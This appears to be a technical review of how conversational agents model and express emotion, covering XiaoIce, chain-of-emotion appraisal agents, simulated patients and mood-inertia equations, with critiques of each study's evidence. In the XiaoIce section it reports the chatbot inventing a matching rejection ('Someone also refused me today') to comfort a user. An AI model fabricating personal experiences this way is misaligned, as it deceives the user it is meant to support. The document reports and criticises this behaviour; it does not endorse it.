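Happiness is the only emotion that gets the same emotion in response. Svikhnushina and Pu advise designers to mirror positive emotions but to treat negative ones carefully and avoid, for example, minimising emotional distance. They also criticise the Emotional Chatting Machine for learning to follow patterns in human conversations. That criticism is less fair, because the program expresses whichever emotion is specified as input.

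MIME appeared a month later and partly meets these expectations, because it mixes some positive emotion into its replies to unhappy users. But it groups anger and sadness together as negative emotions, whereas the participants wanted quite different responses to each. One said a chatbot should tell an angry user, "If you don't calm down, I will turn off." Participants also wanted specific feedback, and several thought very positive replies from someone they barely knew would be awkward.

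None of the 18 participants had used a chatbot built for open conversation, so they were describing what they imagined they would like, and the sample is too small to show how common each preference is. The table also can't serve as a set of rules, because the best response depends on what caused the emotion. Disengaging may be reasonable when a user is abusive, but it would be a terrible response to a traveller who is angry because the agent gave them the wrong time.

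Chatbots can also show interest without expressing much emotion. Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) analysed 1,920 conversations between people and four chatbots, including MIME, in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*. In their first reply, the chatbots asked a question 53% of the time and expressed sympathy 19% of the time. Svikhnushina and Pu also note that an emotional speaker and an empathetic listener normally show very different emotions and intentions.

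### XiaoIce: a profile for the reply

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Before each reply, one of XiaoIce's modules writes two profiles. The first, **e**_Q, describes the user's topic, intention, emotion, opinion and, where available, age, interests and personality. The second, **e**_R, specifies the same attributes for the reply. Hand-made rules derive the reply's emotion, intention and opinion from the user's profile, while its age, interests and personality come from a fixed persona, which in China was an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

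In one conversation, a user who had been sad and nervous but was now neutral asked about XiaoIce's enthusiasm for a singer. The profile for the reply specified a happy emotion and a positive opinion, so the reply was meant to sound happier than the user, which fit XiaoIce's music-loving persona.

The profiles affected the reply in two ways. A neural network that wrote candidate replies combined them into a single list of numbers,

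**v** = σ(**W**_Qᵀ**e**_Q + **W**_Rᵀ**e**_R),

where the **W**s are learned weights and σ squeezes each result to between 0 and 1. The network received **v** at every word. XiaoIce also retrieved candidates from databases of existing text, and 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. A ranking program then compared each candidate's profile with **e**_R, along with its relevance and coherence.

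This gave XiaoIce a persona baseline, which the Emotional Chatting Machine and MIME lacked. But it still computed the emotion anew for each reply. Its working memory kept emotion labels from earlier in a session but started each new session empty, and it had no mood of its own that changed gradually. It could also match a user by inventing a similar experience. When one user said that a woman had rejected him that day, XiaoIce replied, "What a coincidence! Someone also refused me today." It then complimented and encouraged him, which it could have done without the false claim.

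The developers tested the module on Weibo. The number of turns per session, their main measure of success, didn't change significantly. Active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but the developers give no matching figure for users without the module, so it's hard to know how much of this growth the module caused. Neither number measures whether the emotions fitted the conversations.

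### What large language models made obsolete

A developer can now make a model express a chosen emotion with one line of text. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, with 3 billion parameters, an instruction of the form "Always reply in anger". Another language model judged that 98.96% of the replies to new test messages had the requested emotional style. The Emotional Chatting Machine's 77% isn't directly comparable, because it came from a different judge, language and dataset, but that system's special memories are clearly no longer necessary. Developers can also adjust the strength of an emotion inside the model. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) does this by adding emotion vectors to a model's activations, though strong settings start to change the meaning of the reply.

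One sample message from Wang and colleagues describes a brainstorming session that produced good ideas and a successful product launch. The model was instructed to reply to it in anger. An angry reply would count as a success because the test measures only whether the model expresses the assigned emotion.

Some researchers have tried to automate the choice of emotion. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (2021) treats the agent's next emotion as a change from its previous one that depends on the conversation and a specified personality. *Personality-affected Emotion Generation in Dialog Systems* (2024) adds a model of mood and counts a choice as right if it matches the emotion of the original speaker in a collection of dialogues. This approach gives the agent's character a role, but the test counts as wrong any other emotion that would have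 suited the situation equally well.

Developers can also let the language model choose the emotion. In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (2023), the model is instructed to play the listener without being given an emotion to express. It chooses a tone as it writes, and the developer can't see what the choice depended on. The tone might reflect the persona or an appraisal of the event, or simply follow the user's latest message.

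## Appraising the situation before replying: the chain-of-emotion agent

Croissant and colleagues built an agent in which the model writes down what its character feels, and why, before it replies. This lets the developer inspect the agent's choice of tone. The software keeps these notes for the rest of the conversation, and the team calls the resulting sequence a chain of emotion.

### Two requests for each reply

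The developer begins by writing a role. In the team's game, the model plays Chibitea, a reserved, sensitive but also fun-loving creature who has been with a partner for seven years and expects a proposal soon. The role also gives Chibitea the aim of reminding the partner of their good times together.

Each time the player sends a message, the software adds it to the memory and makes two requests to the model. In the first, it sends the conversation and the earlier notes, and prompts the model to describe briefly how Chibitea feels and why, given the situation and the character's personality. This request ends with "Chibitea feels:", which the model completes. The software stores the answer as a new note. In the second request, it sends everything in the memory, including that note, and prompts the model for two or three sentences of dialogue, the only output the player sees.

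Suppose the traveller from the running example is talking to an agent of this kind. Its role describes a calm, conscientious railway assistant who wants to get people where they need to be. By the third message, the memory holds two notes, one about being friendly and ready to help and one about regretting the wrong train time. The traveller now apologises for getting angry and explains that their father is in hospital. When asked what the assistant feels, the model might write that it is concerned, because the traveller is trying to reach a sick parent and the wrong time may have delayed them, and that it no longer minds the anger. In the second request, the model could use that note to write a short, kind acknowledgement and give the time of the next train.

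When the traveller then asks a practical question, the concern is still in the prompt, so the reply can be gentle even though the question is neutral. This isn't guaranteed, because the model writes a new note for each message and could write that the assistant feels fine. Still, a written note can preserve distinctions that numbers lose. Distress and pity had identical values in Gebhard's table, but a note that gives a reason shows whose father is ill, which tells the two emotions apart.

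### A test of emotional understanding

The team ran three experiments in 2023, all with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between versions are still worth examining.

The first experiment used the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which has 42 multiple-choice questions about what someone would most likely feel in a given situation. Each question has five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. In the first version, the model was given a solved example and one question at a time. In the second, it was also given all the earlier questions and its own answers. The third version added an appraisal step by changing the solved example so that its answer worked out the person's emotion from the situation before picking an option.

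The model got 24 questions right in the first version, 31 with memory and 35 with memory and appraisal, so most of the improvement came from memory. According to Croissant and colleagues, the appraisal version did at least as well as the others on every question except one, where it chose "distressed" instead of "scared". It therefore gained five questions over the memory version and lost one. If appraisal made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time.

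The test also only measures whether the model can infer what someone else feels. A dialogue agent needs this ability, but an agent that has it could still mirror the user's feelings.

### Breaking up with Chibitea

In the second experiment, the team sent the same messages to three versions of Chibitea. In these messages, the partner announces a breakup, then asks how Chibitea feels, what the memories of their time together bring up and whether Chibitea will be all right. The first version had no memory, the second had the conversation so far, and the third had both the conversation and the chain of emotion.

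Without memory, Chibitea had forgotten the breakup by the next message and reported "a mix of excitement and anticipation". The version with memory was "shocked and hurt" and later offered to fight for the relationship. The chain-of-emotion version wrote "I never expected this" but said in the same reply that it respected the decision. One message later, it was willing to let the partner go.

The team describes these emotions as more complex, which seems fair. But Chibitea was supposed to want to stay together, and the version with the emotional state gave up earliest. This might be partly because the appraisal question covers the character's situation and personality but not its aims.

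A word-counting program also scored the replies on six measures. Only the authenticity score differed significantly, at 82.6 per sentence for the chain of emotion, 61.9 for memory and 61.5 for no memory. Each version produced only one conversation, of 22 to 27 sentences, so the result could easily depend on this particular breakup.

The third experiment is more informative because people took part. Thirty players each broke up with all three versions in a short video game, in varying order, and rated each version on 12 items. The table shows the three items with significant differences, along with warmth.

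| Item | No memory | Memory | Chain of emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reactions were natural | 4.43 | 4.89 | 5.71 |
| The agent reacted to my input | 5.43 | 6.29 | 6.54 |
| The agent is sensitive to others' feelings | 5.14 | 5.39 | 6.25 |
| How warm was the agent? | 6.07 | 6.38 | 5.55 |

The preprint by Croissant and colleagues gives the scale as 0 to 6, but several averages are above 6, so the scale probably went up to 7.

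The comparison with the memory version matters most, since practically every chatbot now keeps the conversation in its prompt. The chain of emotion did better than that version on naturalness (*p* = 0.05) and sensitivity (*p* = 0.04), but not significantly better on reacting to input. These results are weak, because one or two of the 12 items might reach this level by chance, and none of the three would be significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. However, the team's follow-up tests seem to treat one player's three ratings as coming from three different people, which usually makes real differences harder to detect.

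The chain-of-emotion agent also had the lowest average for warmth, although the differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). If the pattern is real, players found this agent more sensitive without finding it warmer. That would make sense for a character who has just been left and whose language was measurably less positive than the other two versions' language.

Even if the improvement is real, appraisal may not have caused it. The chain-of-emotion agent also had an extra request to the model and extra text in its prompt. A fairer comparison would give another version an extra step with no emotional content, such as summarising the conversation. Croissant and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink with better models, which is plausible because many current models already reason before they answer.

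### Can an appraisal copy the user?

In principle, appraisal prevents mirroring because the agent's emotion follows from its own goals, so the wrong train time angers the traveller but makes the assistant regretful.

The experiments don't show that the appraisal step reduces mirroring. In the breakup scene, the player's message is calm and apologetic, while Chibitea is sad and vulnerable, so the agent with the appraisal step isn't copying the player. But the version with memory and no appraisal step was also shocked and hurt by the message, apparently because gpt-3.5-turbo could work out from the role alone that Chibitea would take the news badly. The team also didn't measure how closely any version followed the player's emotions.

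Appraisal could also fail because a language model writes it with the user's message in the prompt. If the message is full of dread, "dread" is a likely way to complete a sentence about what the agent feels. The software would then store the copied emotion and include it in every later request. The architecture would make mirroring worse, because the dread would stay in the agent's emotional state after the user had calmed down.

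Two tests would help settle this. The first, already suggested for companion chatbots, keeps the event the same and changes only the wording. The agent's concern should be similar each time, though not identical, since a desperate message can mean the father is very ill. The second keeps the message the same and changes the agent's goals. For example, an assistant that cares only about selling tickets should react differently from one that cares about the traveller. If the emotion changes with the wording but not with the goals, the agent is still mirroring the user, and its "appraisal" only adds an explanation.

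In *Can Generative Agents Predict Emotion?*, Regan, Iwahashi and colleagues (2024) ran something close to the first test, though for a different purpose. They had GPT-4 write 428 five-scene stories, without emotional words, from situations known to cause negative emotions in people. After each scene, their agent summarised its earlier memories and compared the new scene with the summary. GPT-3.5-Turbo then filled in a standard mood questionnaire for the agent, rating ten positive and ten negative emotions from 1 to 5.

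When a story contained no emotional words, the agent often missed the intended emotion. In one story, a lonely person sits at home while the neighbours have a party, and the agent interpreted the quiet as peaceful. In another, someone afraid of giving a presentation checks the slides, rehearses and tests the equipment, and the agent noted how well prepared the speaker was. This suggests that the model relied heavily on emotional wording, which is what a mirroring agent would copy.

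But the rewriting had removed information as well as tone. A person who read only that the speaker had tested the equipment wouldn't know about the fear either. Regan and colleagues recommend giving the same stories and questionnaire to people. Until someone does, it's unclear how many of these mistakes are due to the model.

The comparison with memories made little difference on average. Positive and negative emotions each have a total score that can range from 10 to 50. Relative to a questionnaire with no story, the lowest positive score during a story was 18.0 points lower with the comparison and 18.7 points lower without it. The highest negative score was 1.6 points higher with the comparison and 0.3 points higher without it.

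The memories did help in some stories. When a fight between brothers continued with no parents around, the agent without memories became more positive in the last scene, while the agent with memories became less positive. But they didn't work as intended in the team's opening example, where an empty park should seem lonelier to an agent that has just seen people playing football there. The agent with those memories had a higher negative score (15 against 10, summing the individual ratings), but its positive score was higher by even more (31 against 21). The memories seem to have made it more emotional in general, rather than lonelier.

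### Emotions from outside the conversation

An agent isn't mirroring the user if its emotion comes from another source. In *Self-Emotion Blended Dialogue Generation in Social Simulation Agents*, Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2024) gave agents a "self-emotion", a feeling caused by an event unrelated to the conversation. In their example, a friend announces that she has passed the bar exam. A listener who has just been promoted suggests a party, while one who failed the same exam offers polite congratulations.

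The team described the self-emotion in three ways: a bare label such as "excited", a label with a recent event that caused it, and a version that also drew on the agent's past. They had five language models continue 2,547 conversations from a public dataset and choose from 11 conversational strategies, such as sympathising, encouraging or asking for details. The score measured how similar the model's choices were to those of human annotators, with 100 meaning identical.

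Averaged over the five models, the score rose from 31.1 without a self-emotion to 36.4 with one tied to a recent event. The weaker models gained most. Llama-2-7B rose from 27.7 to 40.3 when the emotion drew on the agent's past. GPT-4, the strongest model, rose only from 45.4 to 47.4 with a recent event, and fell to 40.7 with only an emotion label and to 38.9 with an emotion that drew on the past.

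These results are a little strange because the self-emotions were invented. There is no reason they should match what the real speakers felt that day, so the agents can't have scored better by having the right emotion. Perhaps the invented events gave the weaker models more to say, which led them to use a wider range of strategies. GPT-4 may not have needed that help.

People who compared whole conversations preferred those with self-emotion. A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on such conversations beat an otherwise similar one by 19 points on how human it seemed and by 11 points on empathy. But two copies of a model wrote each conversation, so the raters were judging exchanges they hadn't taken part in. A user whose father is in hospital might be less pleased to hear about the agent's promotion.

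Self-emotion can affect decisions as well as tone. The team simulated groups of six agents planning things such as a trip or a mobile app, and compared their decisions with those made without self-emotions. About 51% of decisions changed when the self-emotions were positive and 66% when they were negative. In one discussion, a developer who was sad about being turned down for promotion objected to a programming language that the same character had accepted without the sadness, and the group chose another.

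Some of these changes were tiny, such as spending $20 instead of $30 on dinner. The comparison also doesn't show how often decisions would change if the same group without self-emotions repeated the discussion. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, the true effect is probably smaller than these percentages. Still, the example shows a danger for a practical assistant, which should never let a bad day affect which train it recommends. It's debatable whether such an assistant should have bad days at all.

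### A private reaction and a regulated reply

Even when an emotion fits the situation, it may be wrong for the agent to express it in full. If the railway assistant is horrified by its mistake, the traveller needs only an apology and the correct time. In *Feeling First, Speaking Second*, Buscaroli and Tamburini (2026) built an agent that separates its private reaction from what it says.

For each message, the software makes several requests to a small model, Qwen3 4B Thinking. The model interprets the message, and the software uses the interpretation to search the agent's memories. The model then updates written descriptions of the agent's mood and relationship with the user, and updates the agent's progress towards its goals. Next, it writes a plan for the reply, then a private monologue that it is instructed to leave unfiltered. In the last request, the model combines the monologue and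 the plan into the reply, with instructions to show more emotion when the feeling is intense or the character is impulsive.

The developers tested two characters, with a person playing the other side. Luca, a cynical intellectual, goes to therapy for the first time, and Mario, an innocent worker, is interrogated by the police about a crime. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 54 turns from four conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The private monologues scored 4.78 for plausibility in both settings. Luca scored 4.20 and Mario 3.50 for how well their replies balanced feeling and plan.

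Mario reacts too calmly when the officer reveals that his colleague Giulia has been found dead. He answers, "I was shocked to hear from you about Giulia's death", and then says he is innocent. Buscaroli and Tamburini blame the order of the steps. The plan to cooperate was already fixed when the model wrote the terrified monologue, and the final step mostly followed the plan. They suggest writing the monologue first, so that Mario's fear can change the plan.

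That sounds sensible for a character in a story, but they haven't tested it or removed any steps to see which ones matter. The model's size may also have contributed. In the same interrogation, Mario claims to have watched television from the evening until eight in the morning. A railway assistant should usually do what Mario did and follow a good plan instead of panicking.

The "appraisal" monologue explains an emotion that an earlier step chose, because the model updates the mood first and is then told to justify it in the monologue. The developers also left the agent's goals out of the monologue, partly to keep the prompt simple for a small model, and they acknowledge that this departs from appraisal theory. Omitting the goals removes the main thing that could make the agent's emotion differ from the user's. The final step might stop the agent from showing a copied emotion, but that emotion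 would stay in its mood.

The characters were also less distinctive than they were supposed to be. On a personality questionnaire with scores from 1 to 5, Luca, the cynic, should have scored 1.11 for agreeableness and 1.00 for conscientiousness, but the agent scored 3.11 and 2.89. The developers report a cosine similarity of 0.91 between the intended and actual profiles, but this measure is always fairly high when all the scores are positive.

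### Simulated patients and four kinds of appraisal

The most thorough appraisal system of this kind, described in *CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), simulates patients so that nursing students can practise difficult conversations. It is based on Scherer's Component Process Model, a theory in which people evaluate an event through a series of checks. The simulated patient's emotional state consists of ten emotions, including fear, anger, relief and interest, each with an intensity from 1 to 5.

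When the nurse says something, one request to the model (GPT-5.6 Luna) works out what happened and how it relates to this patient's concerns. Four more requests then assess

- relevance, or whether it matters to the patient
- implications, including who caused it and what it will probably lead to
- coping potential, or whether the patient can change the situation or adapt to it
- normative significance, or whether it fits the patient's values and idea of respectful care.

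Each assessment is then reviewed in light of the other three. An integration step raises or lowers each emotion by one point or leaves it unchanged, so no emotion can jump from one extreme to the other in a single turn. Finally, a critic can send the work back for revision, for example if the patient suddenly feels relieved although the nurse has offered only reassurance and the problem remains.

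The coping check shows why an agent and a user might feel differently about the same news. The traveller can't do anything about their father's illness, which makes fear likely. The railway assistant can't either, but it can find the next train, so concern and determination fit better.

This design also protects against mirroring in a way that the chain of emotion doesn't. Croissant and colleagues have the model read the user's message and name the agent's emotion in a single step. Here, the prompts for the first step and three of the four assessments tell the model not to infer specific emotions, while the prompt for the fourth, the implications check, tells it only not to update the patient's emotional state. The integration step then chooses the emotions from a summary of the assessments and the patient's previous state, without receiving the nurse's message itself. An angry tone can still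 get through if an assessment quotes it as evidence, but usually as a fact about the situation, such as "the nurse is being disrespectful", which a patient could respond to with fear as easily as with anger.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on 39 conversations with nursing students and on 120 single remarks written by nursing experts, some of them deliberately harsh or unusual. Twelve other experts rated the plausibility of the emotional changes in the conversations at 4.41 out of 5, while four language models gave much lower average ratings, between 2.69 and 3.46. The experts know real patients, but the language models may have penalized small inconsistencies over a long conversation more heavily.

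The experts also compared the system with six simpler ways of prompting the same model. They preferred the full system's emotional changes to those from a plain request in 37 of 50 pairs and preferred the plain request's in 6, with 7 ties. The closest competitor was a method in which the model criticised and revised its own answer, and the experts preferred the full system to it by 31 to 10, with 9 ties. The differences were smaller in the language-model judges' scores, which put the full system 0.07 to 0.24 points ahead of the stronger alternatives. Not all of these gaps were statistically significant.

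The team then removed seven components one at a time, which none of the other projects had done. Every removal lowered the average rating from all four judges.

| Removed component | Effect on the average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| First step, relating the remark to the patient | 0.14 to 0.37 lower, significant for every judge |
| Implications check | 0.11 to 0.37 lower, significant for every judge |
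| Review of each assessment against the others | Lower, significant for every judge |
| Normative check | Slightly lower, not significant for one judge |
| Critic | Slightly lower, not significant for one judge |

The first two rows are the best evidence in this group of studies that appraisal itself helps. Both components connect a remark to what this patient cares about, and the ratings dropped without them. But the drops are modest for a system that makes about eleven requests to the model before replying. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these requests may slow the conversation.

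The critic might matter more than the table suggests. One of its jobs is to keep emotions consistent from turn to turn, but the team measured the effect of each removal only on single remarks, with no earlier turns.

The tests also don't show whether the agent mirrors the user. The student nurses were mostly polite and reassuring, so a patient who gradually became calmer could have been appraising their care or copying their tone. The harsher single remarks are more useful, but the judges rated whether each change was plausible, not whether it followed the nurse's emotion. The team wrote 12 patient profiles but didn't compare them. An easy and direct test of whether the system appraises the situation would be to give all 12 patients the same remark and check whether their emotions differ in the ways their concerns would predict.

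## An emotional state with inertia, kept outside the model

The notes in a chain-of-emotion agent preserve what the agent felt, but nothing stops the model from writing a very different feeling in the next note. A developer can instead store the agent's mood as numbers and use an equation to limit how fast they change. Sukesh Subaharan, an independent researcher, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*. Ordinary code outside the model updated three numbers, for valence, arousal and dominance, at each turn and wrote them into the prompt, so the method should work with almost any chatbot.

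Subaharan argues that agents have memory but lack emotional inertia. An agent can have the whole conversation in its prompt and still turn from compassionate to cold in a single message.

### Two ways to update a mood

Both of Subaharan's rules need an estimate of the emotion in the latest exchange, *â*ₜ. First-order smoothing moves the agent's state, *a*ₜ, part of the way towards that estimate:

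*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + α(*â*ₜ − *a*ₜ)

Here *t* is the turn number, and α is the fraction of the gap that the state closes each turn. At α = 0.5 it closes half the gap, and at α = 1 it copies the estimate.

The momentum rule also keeps track of how fast the state is changing, *u*ₜ:

*u*ₜ₊₁ = μ*u*ₜ + (1 − μ)(*â*ₜ − *a*ₜ)

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *u*ₜ₊₁

The inertia coefficient μ (0 ≤ μ < 1) sets how much of the previous change carries over into the next one, while 1 − μ sets how strongly the new estimate pulls on the state. A falling mood will therefore keep falling for a while after the upset has ended.

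The table applies both rules to the made-up valences of the traveller's five messages. The agent starts with *a* and *u* at zero.

| Message | Traveller's valence | Smoothing, α = 0.5 | Momentum, μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting | +0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Anger over the wrong train time | −0.8 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Apology and news of the hospital | −0.6 | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| Practical question | 0.0 | −0.24 | −0.41 |
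| News that the father is well | +0.8 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

For the angry message, the previous change is 0.04 and the gap is −0.84. Under the momentum rule, the new change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × (−0.84) = −0.136, which takes the state from 0.04 to about −0.10.

With momentum, the agent barely reacts to the anger. Its mood is lowest two messages later, during the practical question, and is still low when the traveller reports that their father is well. Smoothing gives a more sensible sequence. The agent's mood is lowest at the hospital news, stays subdued during the practical question and is mildly positive at the end.

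The delay would be even longer in Subaharan's system, because its estimate covers both the user's message and the agent's reply, so the code can't update the state until the agent has replied. The agent would answer the good news with its state still at −0.41, where it was after the practical question.

### Twenty-five scripted turns

To test the rules, Subaharan wrote a script for one side of a 25-turn philosophical conversation. The script becomes hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Four versions of the agent each went through it five times, with different random seeds for the model's word choices. One version was stateless, meaning it kept no emotional state between turns.

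Subaharan counted an agent as recovered if its valence rose above zero at some point after its minimum. The other measure was hysteresis, the dependence of a system's state on how it got there. Subaharan measured it as the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve. A large area means the agent's mood returned by a very different path from the one it took down.

| Version | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
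|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| First-order, α = 1 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Momentum, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

The versions that recovered did so at around turn 14, just as the script became friendly. Subaharan concludes that moderate inertia gives an agent a lasting mood that can still change, whereas too much inertia stops it from responding when circumstances improve. The stateless agent's failure to recover means little because its valence stayed near zero throughout, so it had almost nothing to recover from.

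### How much the equation already explains

The first-order version used α = 1, which reduces the rule to *a*ₜ₊₁ = *â*ₜ, so the state is just the latest estimate, one turn late. The experiment therefore didn't test smoothing, although the paper describes this version's curve as smooth. The stateless agent used the same estimates without the delay. If the two versions behaved differently, the cause must be either that one of them had its state written into the prompt or that their code differed in some way the paper doesn't mention.

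The momentum rule's behaviour is also fairly predictable. Suppose that the estimate stays at a constant value *c*. Combining the two lines of the rule gives

*a*ₜ₊₁ = 2μ*a*ₜ − μ*a*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)*c*

and the solutions depend on the roots of *z*² − 2μ*z* + μ = 0. For any μ between 0 and 1, the roots are complex numbers, μ ± *i*√(μ(1 − μ)), which means that the state swings back and forth around *c* before settling. One full swing takes about 14 turns at μ = 0.8 and 28 turns at μ = 0.95. The swings shrink by a factor of √μ per turn, or about 0.89 and 0.97.

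If a user stays mildly unhappy at −0.5, an agent with μ = 0.8 sinks to −0.74 by the sixth message, then rises above the user's level to about −0.39 by the thirteenth. The rule resists sudden changes but exaggerates lasting ones. Smoothing with α below 1 also resists sudden changes, but it never overshoots a constant input.

The equation only partly explains the failure to recover at μ = 0.95. At that setting, half a swing takes 14 turns, and only 12 turns remain once the reconciliation starts, so a slow recovery was likely. But if the estimates had been 0 for five turns, −1 during the hostile part and +1 from turn 14, the agent with μ = 0.8 would have become positive at turn 15 and the one with μ = 0.95 at turn 20. The real estimates must have been less favourable, perhaps because the friendly lines scored only weakly positive. Subaharan acknowledges that the high-inertia agent might recover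 in a longer conversation.

The hysteresis scores are also hard to interpret. A rule with α = 1 has no memory beyond the previous turn, yet it scored 4.36. The formula compares the turns before the low point with those after it, so even a memoryless agent can get a nonzero score if the two parts of the script differ.

Subaharan borrows the idea of inertia from human psychology, where it isn't usually a sign of health. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* measures inertia by how strongly the intensity of an emotion at one moment predicts its intensity at the next. High inertia may mean that someone's emotions no longer respond properly to events. *What happens at night?* reviews evidence linking inertia, especially of negative emotions, to neuroticism and depression, though some studies found no such links. A developer therefore can't assume that more inertia makes an agent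 more humanlike in a good way. But people with healthy emotions have some inertia too, so this evidence doesn't show that an agent should have none.

### A delayed copy of the user

Subaharan got the estimates from VADER, the word-list program, applied to text that included the user's words. An angry message therefore lowers the agent's valence because it contains angry words, whoever is to blame. Even with inertia, the agent still partly mirrors the user, because its state is partly a delayed and distorted copy of the user's emotions.

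The results suggest that the user's side of the conversation strongly influenced the agent's emotional state. Subaharan reports zero or negligible variation in hysteresis between runs. The agent's replies presumably differed between runs, so the scores should have varied if the replies had a strong influence. But this is hard to reconcile with the gap between the stateless and first-order versions, which only the replies could explain if the code was otherwise the same. The five runs also used the same script and gave nearly identical scores, so together they are closer to one observation than to five.

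The other two numbers, arousal and dominance, add very little. The program uses the strength of the sentiment as arousal, and VADER's positive score minus its negative score as dominance. An unpleasant message therefore always gets low dominance, so the system can't tell anger from fear, which differ mainly in dominance.

Persona doesn't enter the equations either, and every agent starts at zero. Developers could fix this while keeping the update rules. They could replace VADER's estimate with an appraisal, so that the traveller's anger produces a value for regret, which the rule then phases in and out. They could also add a pull towards the persona baseline. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* does this by giving a simulated patient's default state a weight of 0.1 at every turn.

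Before the experiment, Subaharan confirmed that different fixed states changed the tone of a reply to the same prompt. But the experiment's reported results all describe the three stored numbers, and no people rated the replies, so it is unknown whether a reader would have noticed any difference between the four agents.

### Talking plants

Adding the parts of an emotional system one at a time shows more clearly which ones matter. Vekić, Salah and Akdag did this with potted plants in *Emotional Plants* (2026). Sensors measured each plant's soil moisture, light, temperature and humidity, and GPT-4.1 mini spoke for the plant. The team replayed the same sensor data to six versions of the agent. The data covered a good day, with comfortable conditions, and a bad day, with late watering and poor light.

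| Agent | Emotional components | Reaction to events |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin | None | No emotional state to measure |
| Trixie | Scores the event before replying | Intermediate |
| Katya | Scores its own reply afterwards | Strongest |
| Alex | Both | Controlled |
| Luka | Both, with longer emotional episodes | Controlled |
| Ian | Both, with episodes and long-term emotional memory | Controlled |

The team calls each scoring step an appraisal, but it is mainly a classifier that detects emotion in text. The program then updates the state with a form of first-order smoothing:

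new state = old state + ω(1 − σ) × (event − old state)

A language model provides the intensity ω, and the stability σ is 0.5. If ω lies between 0 and 1, the state closes at most half the gap. The state also fades over time.

Across 3,443 responses, the agents with both scoring steps had the steadiest emotional states. The agents' wording also differed. When the air was warm and damp enough for fungus, Katya felt the risk "creeping in" and hoped to thrive without worry, while Alex explained that its roots needed good airflow.

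Vekić and colleagues credit the step after the reply as the main source of stability, but Katya had only that step and was the most volatile of all. A better explanation is that using both the event and the reply helped, because their effects partly opposed each other. The event tended to push the state down, and the reply brought it back towards the baseline.

Luka and Ian reacted about as calmly as Alex, so the longer episodes and the memory seem to have added little in this test. But the experiment can't show whether inertia itself helps, because all five emotional agents had the same smoothing and fading. Testing that would have required an agent that scored events in the same way but jumped straight to the new value. The extra components also made the agents slower. Kevin averaged 1.92 seconds per response, and the three most elaborate agents averaged 4.60.

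### Moods that fade by the clock

Subaharan's rules count messages, not minutes. If the traveller closed the app after the practical question and came back the next morning, the agent would still be at −0.41. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, made the emotional state fade with time instead, in a simulated town of 25 characters:

**s**(*t* + Δ*t*) = **s**(*t*) × 2^(−Δ*t*/*T*)

The state **s** holds valence, arousal and dominance. The team set the half-life, *T*, to 120 minutes, so a valence of −0.8 decays to −0.4 after two hours and −0.2 after four. The characters also store their emotions with their memories, so recalling an old argument can bring back some of the feeling.

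The team removed four components one at a time, using Kimi K2 as the language model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The caption of their results table contradicts itself about which direction counts as an improvement, but the text makes this clear. Without fading, believability dropped by 1.22 points out of 10 and communication by 1.11, while emotional continuity hardly changed. Without the link between emotion and memory, continuity dropped by 1.72. This suggests that the memories kept the characters' emotions consistent and that fading kept those emotions believable.

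However, removing the fading raised the emotional appropriateness score by 1.61 points, more than believability had dropped. Fu and colleagues see this as a realistic trade-off, in which emotional characters sometimes break social norms. That may be acceptable in a simulated town, but it would not justify a railway assistant doing the same.

The full system's effect on empathy depended on the model. With GPT-5.2, its characters showed an average of 28.3% more empathy than characters without an emotional state, but with Grok they showed 5.6% less. The team suggests that Grok may have given too much weight to the character's own feelings and too little to the other person's. Any agent with a mood of its own runs this risk, and consistency doesn't help a user who needs comfort if the agent neglects their feelings.

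### Do the replies follow the stored mood?

A model may not follow the mood in its prompt for long. *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the IT University of Copenhagen, tested how well models hold an assigned emotion. The researchers first tried 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and chose the four that expressed assigned emotions best. They then had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 20 rounds. Each copy had a fixed instruction about its mood, such as feeling "very negative (unpleasant)" and very excited.

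A program scored the emotion in each reply. The table shows the average gap in valence, on a five-point scale, between the two speakers at the start and end of ten conversations.

| Model | Happy and unhappy speakers | Unhappy and neutral speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 → 0.2 | 1.3 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.0 |
| Mistral | 1.9 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 0.8 |

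In three of the models, the speakers ended up with nearly the same valence, despite opposite instructions. The unhappy speaker usually moved towards the other. In one Llama 3.2 conversation, a character who opened by predicting "another disaster" was soon laughing and pumping a fist in the air. Mistral kept most of the gap in valence, but not in arousal. When it played an excited, unhappy speaker and a calm, neutral one, the gap in arousal shrank from 1.7 to 0.1.

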